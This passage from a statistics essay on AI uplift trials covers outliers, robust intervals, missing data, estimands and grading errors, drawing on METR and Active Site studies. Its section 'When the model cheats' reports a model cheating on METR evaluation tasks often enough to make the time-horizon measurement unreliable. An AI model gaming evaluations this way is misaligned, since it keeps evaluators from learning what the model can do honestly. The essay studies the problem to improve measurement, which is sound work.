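| The 85 | 9.6 | −5.6 to 24.7 |
| Both | 15.2 | 6.7 to 23.6 |

Removing both outliers moves the estimate by less than a point but narrows the interval from about 40 points to 17, which turns an inconclusive result into apparently clear evidence of uplift. This happens even though the analyst has collected no new data and now uses results from fourteen people instead of sixteen.

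The interval is narrower because the analyst discarded the scores that contributed most of the spread, and the formula uses only those that remain. The interval describes how the difference would vary across repeated trials in which no run fails and nobody scores near 85. If real repeats would include such results, the averages would vary much more than the interval implies.

The same error appears even when the data contain no outliers. *Contributions to the Theory of Robust Inference* (Salibián-Barrera, 2000), a doctoral thesis, simulated regressions on bell-curve data, dropped any observation more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the fitted line, and ran an ordinary analysis on the rest. With 20 observations and one predictor, the reported standard error of the intercept averaged 0.205, but the estimate's actual standard deviation was 0.256. An error of that size would reduce the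 coverage of a 95% interval to roughly 88%. With three predictors, the reported figure was 0.182 and the true one was 0.322. The gap was smaller with 50 observations but didn't disappear.

A confidence interval for a trimmed mean has to account for the trimming. Yuen's 1974 method does this by calculating the standard error from winsorized scores, in which each trimmed score is replaced by the nearest remaining one. Trimming one score from each end of both arms of the invented trial gives an interval of 5.4 to 25.2 points. Treating the twelve remaining scores as a complete data set would give an interval that is too narrow, 7.8 to 22.8 points.

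Yuen's interval excludes zero and Welch's interval for all sixteen scores includes it, but the two intervals don't contradict each other. The trial provides fairly good evidence that AI access helps people in the middle of the range, but much weaker evidence about the average over everyone, because that average depends on how often runs fail and how often someone excels.

### Cutoffs that look objective

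A numerical cutoff seems to take the decision out of the analyst's hands. Here is what some common ones do to the invented trial:

| Remove scores that are more than | Scores removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations from their arm's mean | none | 16.0 |
| 2 standard deviations from the mean of all sixteen | 85 | 9.6 |
| 3 scaled MADs from their arm's median | 0, 85 | 15.2 |
| 2 scaled MADs from their arm's median | 0, 85 and the control arm's 37 | 17.0 |
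| 3 scaled MADs from the median of all sixteen | 85 | 9.6 |

The rule in the top row removes nothing because the two extreme scores inflate the standard deviation on which its cutoff is based. With eight scores, none can be more than about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so a cutoff of three would never remove any. None of the five rules removes only the failed run, although that is the only score with an obvious reason for being unusual.

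Psychologists disagree about whether to look for outliers within each condition or across the whole trial. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that removing outliers separately within each condition produces too many false positives, and argued that the procedure should ignore which condition a result came from. Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, agreed that removing them within conditions is dangerous, citing false positive rates as high as 20%, but showed that pooling the conditions causes a different problem.

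Karch simulated two groups whose true averages differed by 0.8. When one group scores higher, its best results and the other group's worst stick out from the pooled data. An outlier rule that ignores group membership removes mostly those results, which pulls the two averages together. With bell-curve data, a sample size of 250 and a cutoff of two standard deviations, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% interval contained the true difference only 56% of the time. With a lopsided distribution and a MAD cutoff, the bias was 16% at every sample size. Coverage fell from 86% with the smallest samples to 0% with the largest, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

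In an uplift study, this bias would usually make the AI system look safer than it is, as the two pooled rules in the table do. But it can also make the system look less safe than it is. When Karch gave two groups equal averages but made one four times as variable, pooled removal often created a difference where there was none. The AI arm in the invented trial is nine times as variable as the control arm.

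*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on André's paper, argues that removing outliers within conditions is right when pooled removal would make selection bias worse, and that the choice must depend on how the bad data arise. That seems correct, and it means analysts can't apply a cutoff instead of finding out what happened. Karch recommends robust methods instead of removal. These avoid the false precision, but the analyst still has to say whether the trial was meant to measure the average or the typical participant.

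### Robust estimates inside a bootstrap

A bootstrap interval for a robust estimate may be unreliable because resamples can contain more outliers than the original data. If two of eight scores are outliers, each draw has a 1 in 4 chance of picking one, so the number of outliers in a resample follows a binomial distribution. In about 11% of resamples, four or more of the eight scores are outliers.

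One such resample of the AI arm is 0, 0, 34, 38, 41, 44, 85, 85. The median is still 39.5, but the scaled MAD rises from 10.4 to 33.4, which raises Huber's limit from 14 points to 45. Every score now gets full or nearly full weight, so the robust estimate is almost the same as the ordinary mean.

The problem is worse when the outliers are on the same side. If both extreme scores had been zeros, 2.7% of resamples would contain at least five zeros and have a median of 0. A 95% percentile interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so the lower limit for that arm's median would be 0, even though the other six scores are between 30 and 48. *Predictability Hidden by Anomalous Observations* (2016) uses a similar binomial calculation to find how much contamination the limits of a bootstrap interval can withstand, and shows that resampling methods designed for robustness withstand considerably more than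 conventional ones.

*Bootstrapping Robust Estimates of Regression* (Salibian-Barrera and Zamar, 2002) uses records of international phone calls from Belgium to demonstrate the problem. The records for 1964 to 1969 gave total minutes instead of the number of calls. A robust regression gave little weight to those years, and the resulting estimate was that calls rose by 0.11 units a year. The ordinary bootstrap interval for that estimate ran from 0.00 to 0.28, because some resamples contained too many of the faulty years. The paper's own method gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.20.

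That method gives each observation the weight it had in the original analysis, so a resample with many outliers can't restore their influence. Fixed weights alone would understate the uncertainty, because the weights would differ in another sample. A correction factor makes up for this. For a simple average with known spread, the factor is the sum of the weights divided by the number of scores within Huber's limit. In the AI arm it is 6.66/6 = 1.11, so without the correction the standard error would be about 10% too small.

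### How METR's time horizons respond

The extreme scores in the invented trial are easy to see, but results that look unremarkable can be influential in a fitted curve. METR found this in March 2026 when it tested how its time horizons change under different treatments of the data.

AI agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so fitting it to a failure there flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. With the failures removed, the curve was much steeper, and the 80% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five) almost doubled, to over two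 hours. The failures had therefore raised the 50% estimate and lowered the 80% estimate. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

METR had already corrected a mistake with a similar effect. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, and removing the penalty on March 3 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

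METR also capped task lengths at 8 hours, which amounts to winsorizing them. It had good reason to suspect the longest lengths, since it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The cap lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which METR took as a sign that wildly overestimated long tasks weren't the cause. The test can't detect smaller errors, such as a two-hour task listed as six hours.

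The remaining tests used fits that are less sensitive to surprising results. The standard procedure measures the surprise of a failure as −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. A failure counts 0.69 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%, ten times as much. With squared errors, the figures are 0.25 and 1.0, so the unexpected failure counts only four times as much. Another version caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks.

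These alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons but raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. To see which fits predict best, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but several others, including the standard one, did about as well. The data therefore provide little basis for choosing among these fits, though the choice can change Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

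### When down-weighting is sound

Down-weighting works well when the noise is symmetric and produces more extreme values than a bell curve would. Suppose nine results in ten come from one bell curve and the tenth comes from another with the same centre and three times the spread. The variance of the mean is then 1.8 times what it would be without the wide component, while the variance of Huber's estimator is about 1.3 times that baseline. Using Huber's method would improve precision as much as recruiting nearly 40% more participants. If the results all come from one bell curve, the method loses only about 5% in efficiency.

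The gain can be much larger when the outliers are plain errors. In Amado, Bianco and colleagues' *Robust Bootstrap* (2014), one simulation took 20 observations from a standard bell curve and replaced 10% of them with the value 10. The coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the centre of the good data was:

| Method | Clean data | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 90% | 82% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 87% | 60% |
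| Bootstrap that rarely draws outliers | 87% | 86% |
| Bootstrap of winsorized data | 76% | 67% |

The third method also produced intervals a third as long as the t-interval on the contaminated data. With 50 observations, the t-interval's coverage fell to 5%, while the third method's was 89%. However, the bottom row shows that a robust technique can be overconfident even when nothing is wrong with the data. It is also hard to recognize a score of 85 as an outlier on a scale that ends at 100, whereas a value ten standard deviations from the centre is easy to recognize.

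Robust methods suit completion times well, provided the analyst takes logarithms first. Times are skewed because someone can take five hours longer than average but not five hours less. On a logarithmic scale, taking three times as long as usual is as far from the centre as taking a third of the time. METR found that a symmetric bell curve on this scale describes the scatter in its human task times reasonably well. The difference between arms then becomes a ratio of typical times, which is often what people want to know.

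Evidence of a fault that doesn't depend on the score is better still. If a system log shows that the laptop in the failed run lost power before the participant began, the analyst can remove the 0 without an outlier rule. But someone has to check all sixteen logs by the same standard, without seeing the scores. If the team checks only the runs with surprising results, it will find faults only in those runs, and the low scores it removes will tend to come from the arm it expected to do well. Using the AI system can also cause a fault, and removing the run then biases the comparison even if the log is right.

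Whatever the method, the researchers should fix the rule and the estimand before the trial. Pollet and van der Meij (2017) studied what happens when researchers can report a significant result from an analysis either with or without outliers. For comparisons of two independent groups, 5.2% to 6.9% of tests were significant, compared with the intended 5%. This small increase came from a single choice between two analyses, whereas the researchers in the invented trial could choose among at least five cutoffs, as well as trimming, winsorizing and Huber's method.

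The analyst should apply the same rule to both arms without knowing which is which, calculate a robust average for each arm separately, and then take the difference. Calculating the averages separately avoids Karch's pooling bias, and blinding makes it harder to tune the rule towards a preferred answer. For a bootstrap interval, the program should recompute the weights in every resample, or use the correction described above, and the analyst should check how many resamples are at least half outliers. With eight people per arm, a randomization test is simpler. The program can apply the whole rule, including the weights, to each of the 12,870 possible assignments, so the p-value for no effect accounts for the down-weighting.

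The researchers should also publish the analysis of all the scores next to the robust one. For the invented trial, they would report a mean of 16 points (−3.9 to 35.9) and a trimmed mean of 15.3 points (5.4 to 25.2), and note what happened to the two participants whose scores made the intervals differ.

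## Failed runs, dropouts and rule-breaking that are not random

So far the failed run in the invented trial has counted as a score of 0. Trimming and Huber's method reduce the influence of that score, but neither tests whether 0 was correct. It probably was if the participant gave up. But if the laptop died, the 0 stands in for a missing result, because nobody knows what the participant would have scored. How the analyst should handle a missing result depends mostly on why it is missing.

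### When an analyst can ignore the reason

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when it is safe to ignore the process that makes data go missing. Statisticians now usually divide missing data into three cases:

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance of failure has nothing to do with the participant or the result. For example, a power cut stops every run in the building one Tuesday. Discarding those runs costs precision but causes no bias.
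- **Missing at random.** The chance of failure depends only on things the researchers recorded. Perhaps people in the afternoon session quit more often than people in the morning session, but within each session the quitters would have done as well on average as the rest. Discarding the failures causes a bias that the analyst can correct.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance of failure depends on the result itself, even after allowing for everything on record. People quit because the work is going badly, for instance. The observed data can't supply a correction.

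The name "missing at random" is confusing because the failures it describes aren't random in the everyday sense. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complained that researchers had used the term inconsistently. A trial report is clearer if it lists the recorded variables assumed to explain the failures.

Suppose half the AI arm works in the morning and would average 50 points, while the other half works in the afternoon and would average 30. The arm's true average is 40. If half of the afternoon people quit, two thirds of the remaining scores come from the morning, and the average rises to 43.3. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each remaining afternoon score twice, which brings the average back to 40. The robust weights in the previous section depend on how extreme a score is, but these weights depend on how many similar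 people are missing, so an extreme score can get a weight of 2.

Rubin's conditions also depend on the type of analysis. A Bayesian analysis can ignore the process that causes missing data if the data are missing at random and the quantities that control failure are separate from the ones being estimated. Methods based on repeated sampling, such as the ordinary bootstrap, also need the data to be what Rubin called "observed at random". Missing at random and observed at random together amount roughly to the power-cut case. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) reviews these definitions and several later variants.

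A failure is informative if its probability depends on the arm or on the result the run would have given. You can't tell from the scores alone whether results are missing at random, because that depends on results nobody observed. In an uplift study, it is reasonable to suspect that they are not missing at random, because people who struggle with a task are more likely to abandon it.

### The bias from discarding failures

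Let f be the share of an arm's runs that fail, O the average score of the other runs, and M the average that the failed runs would have had. The average over everyone is (1 − f)O + fM. An analyst who discards the failures reports O instead, so the bias is

O − [(1 − f)O + fM] = f(O − M).

In the invented trial, f is 1/8 and O is 45.7. If the failed run should score 0, discarding it overstates the AI arm's average by 45.7/8 = 5.7 points. The difference rose by the same amount in the previous section when the analyst removed that score.

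For a comparison of two arms, the biases subtract:

f_AI(O_AI − M_AI) − f_control(O_control − M_control).

One arm can lose far more runs than the other without biasing the comparison, as long as the lost runs in each arm would have averaged the same as the remaining runs. But losing the same share of runs in both arms can still bias it. For example, if one run in eight fails in each arm, but the AI arm loses its weakest participants and the control arm loses participants at random, discarding the failed runs makes the AI system look more helpful than it is.

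The formula doesn't include the number of participants, so a larger trial has the same bias. Suppose one AI-arm run in eight fails, the rest average 46 points, and the failed runs would have averaged 22. Discarding the failed runs adds (46 − 22)/8 = 3 points to the estimated uplift. The table uses the spread of scores in the invented trial and assumes the intervals would have exactly 95% coverage without the bias.

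| People per arm | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 points | 7.5 points | 93% |
| 80 | 3 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 800 | 3 | 0.7 | 2% |

With eight people per arm, a bias of this size hardly matters, because chance variation is much larger. With 800 it ruins the interval.

Bootstrapping the surviving runs can't reveal the problem. Every resample of the AI arm would be drawn only from the seven completed runs, so the resampled averages would centre on 45.7 whether the missing score was 0 or 100.

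### What the estimand says about a failure

Drug trials have long had this problem, because patients stop taking their medicine, switch to another or die. The standard guidance is ICH E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. The European Medicines Agency adopted it as *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), and the US Food and Drug Administration adopted it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

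The guideline introduces the term intercurrent event for something that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means, or whether it exists at all. This isn't the same as missing data. A participant who stops consulting the AI system halfway through but finishes the task has had an intercurrent event, and the result still exists. If the participant leaves the study before anyone measures the result, it is missing. The guideline doesn't treat intercurrent events as flaws to eliminate, since they also happen outside trials, and it describes five strategies for handling them:

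- **Treatment policy:** use the result regardless of the event. A person who stops using the AI system stays in the AI arm with the score they got.
- **Composite variable:** make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting anyone who gives up as a failure.
- **Hypothetical:** estimate what the result would have been without the event, such as the score if the laptop had kept working.
- **While on treatment:** use what happened before the event, such as the furthest step a participant reached before quitting.
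- **Principal stratum:** restrict the question to a group defined by how its members would respond to each arm, such as people who would finish whether or not they had AI.

A trial can use different strategies for different events. In an uplift study or a red-team exercise, the choice depends on what caused the failure and what the team wants to know.

| Cause of failure | If the estimand includes the obstacle | If the estimand excludes it |
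|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Keep the score, because real users' software crashes too | Treat the score as missing, or repeat the run |
| Refusal by the model | Keep the score, because refusals are part of the product | Run the trial on a model without safeguards |
| Giving up | Count it as a failure | Estimate what the person would have done by persisting |
| Timeout | Count it as a failure within the time limit | Record that success would have taken longer than the limit |
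| Broken rules | Count the result, however the person or AI agent got it | Count it as a failure, or repeat the run under tighter control |

If a model refuses to help and the participant then fails, that failure is valid evidence about the model with its safeguards on. Discarding such runs would leave mostly the participants whom the model agreed to help, which overstates how much the released product helps. Estimating how much the model would help without its safeguards requires a trial without safety classifiers, like Active Site's, because neither keeping nor discarding the refused runs can measure this.

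Labels such as "dropout" can hide the cause. EMA points out that a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have stopped because the drug wasn't working. In an uplift study, a participant who cites a scheduling conflict may have left because the AI system kept giving bad advice. The EMA guideline recommends planning in advance how to record the reasons for missing data. This takes little effort in a small trial, and a short exit interview on the day a participant leaves will be more reliable than guesswork after the analyst has seen the scores.

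Three of the five strategies (hypothetical, while-on-treatment and principal-stratum) are controversial. Fleming (2025) objects that many drug trials now propose them for their main result, because they use what happened after randomization. The objection also applies to uplift studies. Treatment policy and composite strategies keep everyone in their randomly assigned arm, so randomization still protects the comparison. The other three require assumptions about what people would have done in circumstances that never arose. Still, a safety team sometimes needs to answer a hypothetical question, and it can then report how much the answer depends on those assumptions.

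### Bounds for the failed run

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski proposed a way to handle missing results without guessing why they are missing. The analyst fills in the lowest possible value for every missing result, then the highest, and reports both answers. These worst-case bounds require only that the outcome has known limits and that the analyst knows how many results are missing.

If the failed run in the invented trial had a true score of x, the difference between the arms would be

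(320 + x)/8 − 24 = 16 + x/8,

where 320 is the total of the other seven AI-arm scores. Since x lies between 0 and 100, the difference lies between 16 and 28.5 points. Scoring the failed run as 0 therefore gives the smallest uplift that the data allow. This may be the right choice if the participant gave up, but if the laptop failed, it favours the conclusion that the AI system is safe.

The bounds describe only these sixteen people, so the analyst still has to account for chance variation. Welch's interval runs from −3.9 to 35.9 when x is 0 and from 6.8 to 50.2 when x is 100. The lowest and highest of these limits give a range from −3.9 to 50.2, about a third wider than the interval that treats the 0 as known.

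A tipping-point analysis finds what the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. As x rises from 0, Welch's interval begins to exclude zero at a score of about 13. The lowest score in the control arm is 12, and the lowest completed score in the AI arm is 30. So the trial is inconclusive only if the failed participant would have done about as badly as the worst person without AI. That is easy to believe if the participant walked out after making no progress, but hard to believe if their laptop died at the start. Someone has to judge which values are plausible, but readers can see that judgement and disagree with it.

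Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, are usually narrower because they assume more. They estimate the effect among people who would finish in either arm, and they assume that AI access affects completion in only one direction. Suppose it can cause a run to fail but never prevents a failure. The calculation for the invented trial is then:

1. All eight control runs finished, compared with seven of eight AI runs. About one eighth of the control finishers must therefore be people who would have failed with AI.
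2. Nobody knows who they are, so remove the highest control score, 37. The control average falls to 22.1.
3. Put it back and remove the lowest score, 12. The control average rises to 25.7.
4. Subtract each of these from the average of the seven completed AI runs, 45.7. The bounds are 20.0 and 23.6 points.

The assumption would be reasonable if crashes in the AI software were the only failures. But the AI system might also keep some participants from giving up, and then the true effect can lie outside the bounds.

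### Who counts in the cell-culture task

The Active Site trial gave half of 153 novices access to AI models, and growing cells in culture was the task with the clearest sign of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the result for everyone (the full analysis set) and for the 128 people who came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions (the per-protocol set). An independent committee decided who belonged in the per-protocol set without knowing who was in which arm.

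| Who counts | AI arm | Control | Difference (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| The 128 who stayed | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 17.2 points (1.5 to 31.8) | 0.025 |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* counted the 25 people outside the per-protocol set as non-completers in the full analysis. The counts for this task imply that four of them, two in each arm, had already passed it and were still counted as successes, and that the other 21, 11 in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm, left without passing.

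Discarding the dropouts raises the difference between the arms by 3.6 points, even though the two groups of dropouts were similar in size and pass rate. The AI arm lost 13 people, of whom 15% had passed, and the control arm lost 12, of whom 17% had passed. Under the bias formula, discarding them raises the AI arm's success rate by 13/77 × (79.7% − 15.4%) = 10.9 points and the control arm's by 12/76 × (62.5% − 16.7%) = 7.2 points. The AI arm's rate rises more mainly because the people who stayed in it did better than those who stayed in the control arm.

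The two figures estimate different effects, so neither is simply the correct one. Active Site's plan used a treatment-policy strategy for the main analysis, which counts anyone who left without passing as not having passed, so no outcomes are missing. The per-protocol figure is meant to estimate the effect under ideal attendance. It would do so if the people who left would have passed, had they stayed, as often as the others in their arm. The FDA warns against comparing groups defined by what happened to them after assignment, because the people who leave one arm may differ from those who leave the other.

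In drug trials, including all participants in the analysis is considered cautious because dropouts make the arms look more alike, and a company usually wants to show that its drug works. The same effect helps a developer who hopes to show that its model gives no uplift. The guideline says that the full analysis set is generally not conservative when a trial aims to show that two treatments are equivalent. If 16% of each arm leaves for unrelated reasons and is counted as failing, a true uplift of 20 points among people who stay would appear as 16.8 points. The larger, per-protocol estimate therefore also belongs in a safety report, even though the comparison behind it is less secure.

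Worst-case bounds cover every possible outcome for the 21 people who left without passing. The table shows how the difference in success rates, in percentage points, depends on how many of them would have passed if they had stayed.

| AI-arm leavers who would have passed | No control leavers pass | 5 of 10 pass | All 10 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 11 | 13.6 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 of 11 | 20.1 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
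| All 11 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 14.7 |

The AI arm stays ahead even in the worst case, though only by 0.4 points. Dropout alone therefore can't reverse the result among these participants, although chance variation still could. The p-value is more sensitive to dropout. If one more person in the AI arm had stayed and passed, with nothing else changed, Fisher's test would have given about 0.04 instead of 0.059. The tipping point for finding significant uplift on the task at the 5% level is therefore one person out of 153.

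Lee bounds for the same data run only from 16.4 to 17.7 points. They are narrow because 83% of the AI arm and 84% of the control arm stayed, which leaves almost nobody to trim. But this precision depends on assuming that AI access affects attendance in only one direction. With such similar dropout rates, that means nearly the same people would have left whichever arm they were in. The rates could also match if the control arm lost people who were bored without AI and the AI arm lost people frustrated by bad advice, and then the bounds would be wrong.

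The trial also measured time to success, and for this the team did use a hypothetical strategy. They counted people who left only up to the day they left, which in effect assumes that those people would have gone on to pass at the same rate as those still working. The AI arm passed about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02). This supports some uplift on cell culture, because time carries more information than a pass or a fail. This assumption about dropouts is doubtful if people left because they were failing. At least two people left for reasons unrelated to the quality of the AI's advice, since they withdrew from the AI arm within 48 hours without using it.

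Rule-breaking was less of a problem. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. People who cheated more might have been less willing to admit it, but nothing in the trial suggests there were many of them.

### When the model cheats

An AI agent can also break the rules often enough to make the measurement unreliable. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR used three methods to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

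| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven working weeks. They come from the same runs but measure different things. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, is a composite strategy. It measures how often the model does the job as instructed, which is what an employer would care about. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Neither measures how often the model could have solved the tasks honestly, which a forecast of its abilities needs.

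Discarding the runs assumes that the model, had it not cheated, would have succeeded on them about as often as it did on honest runs at tasks of similar length. This overestimates the model's ability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, and may underestimate it if the model cheats because the shortcut is quicker than work it could have done. Discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for such a strong model, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

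The narrower of the two published intervals is no more trustworthy than the other. It runs from 5 to 40 hours because the calculation treats every cheating run as a known failure. The bootstrap varies the tasks and attempts but not how cheating runs are scored, so the interval contains neither of the other two estimates.

The first and last rows resemble worst-case bounds on the model's ability without cheating, since each cheating run would have either failed or succeeded had the model not cheated. They aren't strict bounds, because a time horizon can fall when successes replace failures on short tasks, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. The range is far too wide to show how capable the model is, and METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, but it based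 this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend rather than on these runs.

Evaluators can close a loophole and rerun the model on the same task, whereas a person who drops out of a human trial can't start again as a novice. METR suspects that the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help. New runs would directly measure how the model performs without the loophole, which is better than any statistical adjustment of the old runs. They would cost money and need checking for new kinds of cheating, but only the affected tasks would need repeating.

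### Tasks that never reach the trial

All of these failures appear in the data, but results can also go missing before a trial begins, and then nobody can count them. METR's February 2026 study of software developers shows how. It measured productivity rather than harmful uplift, but like an uplift trial, it randomly assigned whether people could use AI.

In the study, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. They submitted each task before learning whether they could use AI for it. An earlier version of the study, using AI tools from early 2025, had found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). In the new study, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (interval 15% less to 9% more).

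METR doesn't trust these estimates. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. People would most want AI for the tasks where it saves the most time, so METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

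Withholding tasks before assignment keeps the comparison fair for the remaining tasks but changes the population they represent. The bias formula still applies if O is the average effect on submitted tasks and M the average effect on withheld ones, but nobody knows M or f. The survey reports only the share of developers who withheld some tasks, which isn't enough to calculate f, the share of tasks withheld. Without f, the analyst can't calculate worst-case bounds.

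An analyst can still try out assumptions about the missing data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), reanalysed the data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%.

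This calculation assumes the loss of half the developers and half of everyone's tasks, so the submitted tasks get only a quarter of the total weight. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of each. TFD chose values that lean towards a high speedup and says that the method can't correct for selection. In a tipping-point calculation, if 30% of the relevant tasks were missing, they would need an average speedup of about 53% to raise the overall figure from 6% to 20%. If half were missing, 34% would be enough. Speedups of that size are possible, but the submitted tasks provide little direct evidence for them.

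Some results also went missing after assignment, which is worse for the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks would have taken the longest, the average time without AI is too low, and so is the estimated speedup. METR still considered this problem less severe than the withheld tasks. METR can at least measure it, because it knows which tasks it assigned to each condition.

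METR is considering several changes to the design. If it assigned fixed tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, though they could still refuse to join. Randomizing each developer to work entirely with or without AI would reduce bias in which tasks are included but increase bias in who takes part. Higher pay and shorter experiments might reduce both biases. Participants in an uplift study can't hold back tasks if the researchers choose them, as they did in the laboratory trial. But people used to working with AI may be reluctant to volunteer when they have an even chance of spending eight weeks without it.

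### Are bounds too wide to use?

In small trials, missing results are rarely the main source of uncertainty. For the cell-culture task, the worst-case bounds span about 27 points (0.4 to 27.9), while the published 95% interval spans 30 even though it is calculated as if every outcome were known. In the invented trial, the bounds span 12.5 points and Welch's interval spans 40. Analysts often prefer a method that gives a single estimate with a narrower interval, but width is not a good reason to reject the bounds if they are willing to publish confidence intervals that are even wider.

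The width of the worst-case range also helps with planning. It equals the possible range of scores times the sum of the two failure rates, so halving the failures halves the width, while recruiting more people leaves it unchanged. If Active Site had persuaded half of the 21 people who left without passing to return for a final attempt, the worst-case range would have shrunk to about 14 points. Past a certain size, a trial may gain more by paying people to stay than by recruiting more.

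Analysts who find the worst case absurd can narrow the range by adding one assumption at a time. For example, if a log shows that the failed participant in the invented trial was working normally until the laptop died, the team might assume a score between 30 and 85, the range of the other AI-arm scores. The difference would then lie between about 19.8 and 26.6 points. Readers who reject that assumption can go back to the wider range. A single estimate that discards the failed run also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that the participant would have scored exactly the average of the others.

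Worst-case bounds are sometimes too wide to be useful. If half of each arm drops out, the bounds on the difference in success rates span 100 percentage points, however large the trial. If the outcome has no upper limit, as with the time someone would have needed to finish, the upper bound is infinite. In these cases, a tipping-point analysis still shows how different the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion.

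## Grading errors that differ between the arms

Even when every participant finishes, a grader can misapply the rule for what counts as a success. Such grading errors are separate from the choice of rule, which is what METR's three treatments of cheating runs varied. They do the most damage when their frequency or direction differs between the arms.

### Noise, constant bias and differential error

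Random grading noise moves individual marks up or down. On a scale from 0 to 100, it doesn't change the expected difference between the arms, and the usual standard error already allows for it because it adds to the spread of the scores. A constant bias moves every mark in both arms by the same amount, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other, but not when they take a ratio. Differential grading error doesn't cancel, so it biases the estimated uplift by its full amount.

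Pass-or-fail marks are different, because a grader can err only by failing a real success or passing a real failure. Two rates describe these errors: sensitivity, the share of real successes that graders pass, and specificity, the share of real failures that they fail.

Suppose 20% of people succeed in both arms of an invented trial, so AI access makes no difference. Graders recognize 80% of the real successes in each arm. They wrongly pass 5% of the failures in the control arm and 20% in the AI arm, perhaps because AI-assisted write-ups read better. The pass rates are then:

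control: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20%

AI: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%

The trial would show an uplift of 12 percentage points that doesn't exist. The control figure is correct only because the missed successes and the wrong passes happen to be equally common.

The table shows how other error rates would change the results, both when AI access has no effect and when it raises the true success rate from 20% to 40%.

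| Successes recognized (control, AI) | Failures wrongly passed (control, AI) | Reported uplift if the true uplift is 0 | Reported uplift if it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 80%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 0 | 15 |
| 80%, 80% | 5%, 20% | 12 | 24 |
| 80%, 60% | 5%, 5% | −4 | 7 |

Grading errors that occur at the same rates in both arms can't create an uplift, but they multiply a real one by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 in the second row. In a safety evaluation, that underestimate makes the AI system look less dangerous than it is. In the bottom row, graders are suspicious of AI-assisted work and miss more of its successes, which hides most of a real uplift.

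With 200 results per arm, resampling the marks in the original example gives a 95% interval from about 3.5 to 20.5 points, centred on 12. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference, zero, in only about a fifth of studies. Down-weighting unusual marks can't help, because half of the passes in the AI arm are wrong but look the same in the data as the correct ones.

### Blinding, double grading and adjudication

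Blinding means hiding which arm each result came from, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. It stops graders from marking according to what they expect of AI. But the graders in the invented example respond to writing style, which blinding doesn't hide. The team can reduce this problem by grading something style doesn't affect, such as whether a program runs, or by copying answers into a fixed form before grading. It can also ask graders to guess the arm. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding hasn't worked.

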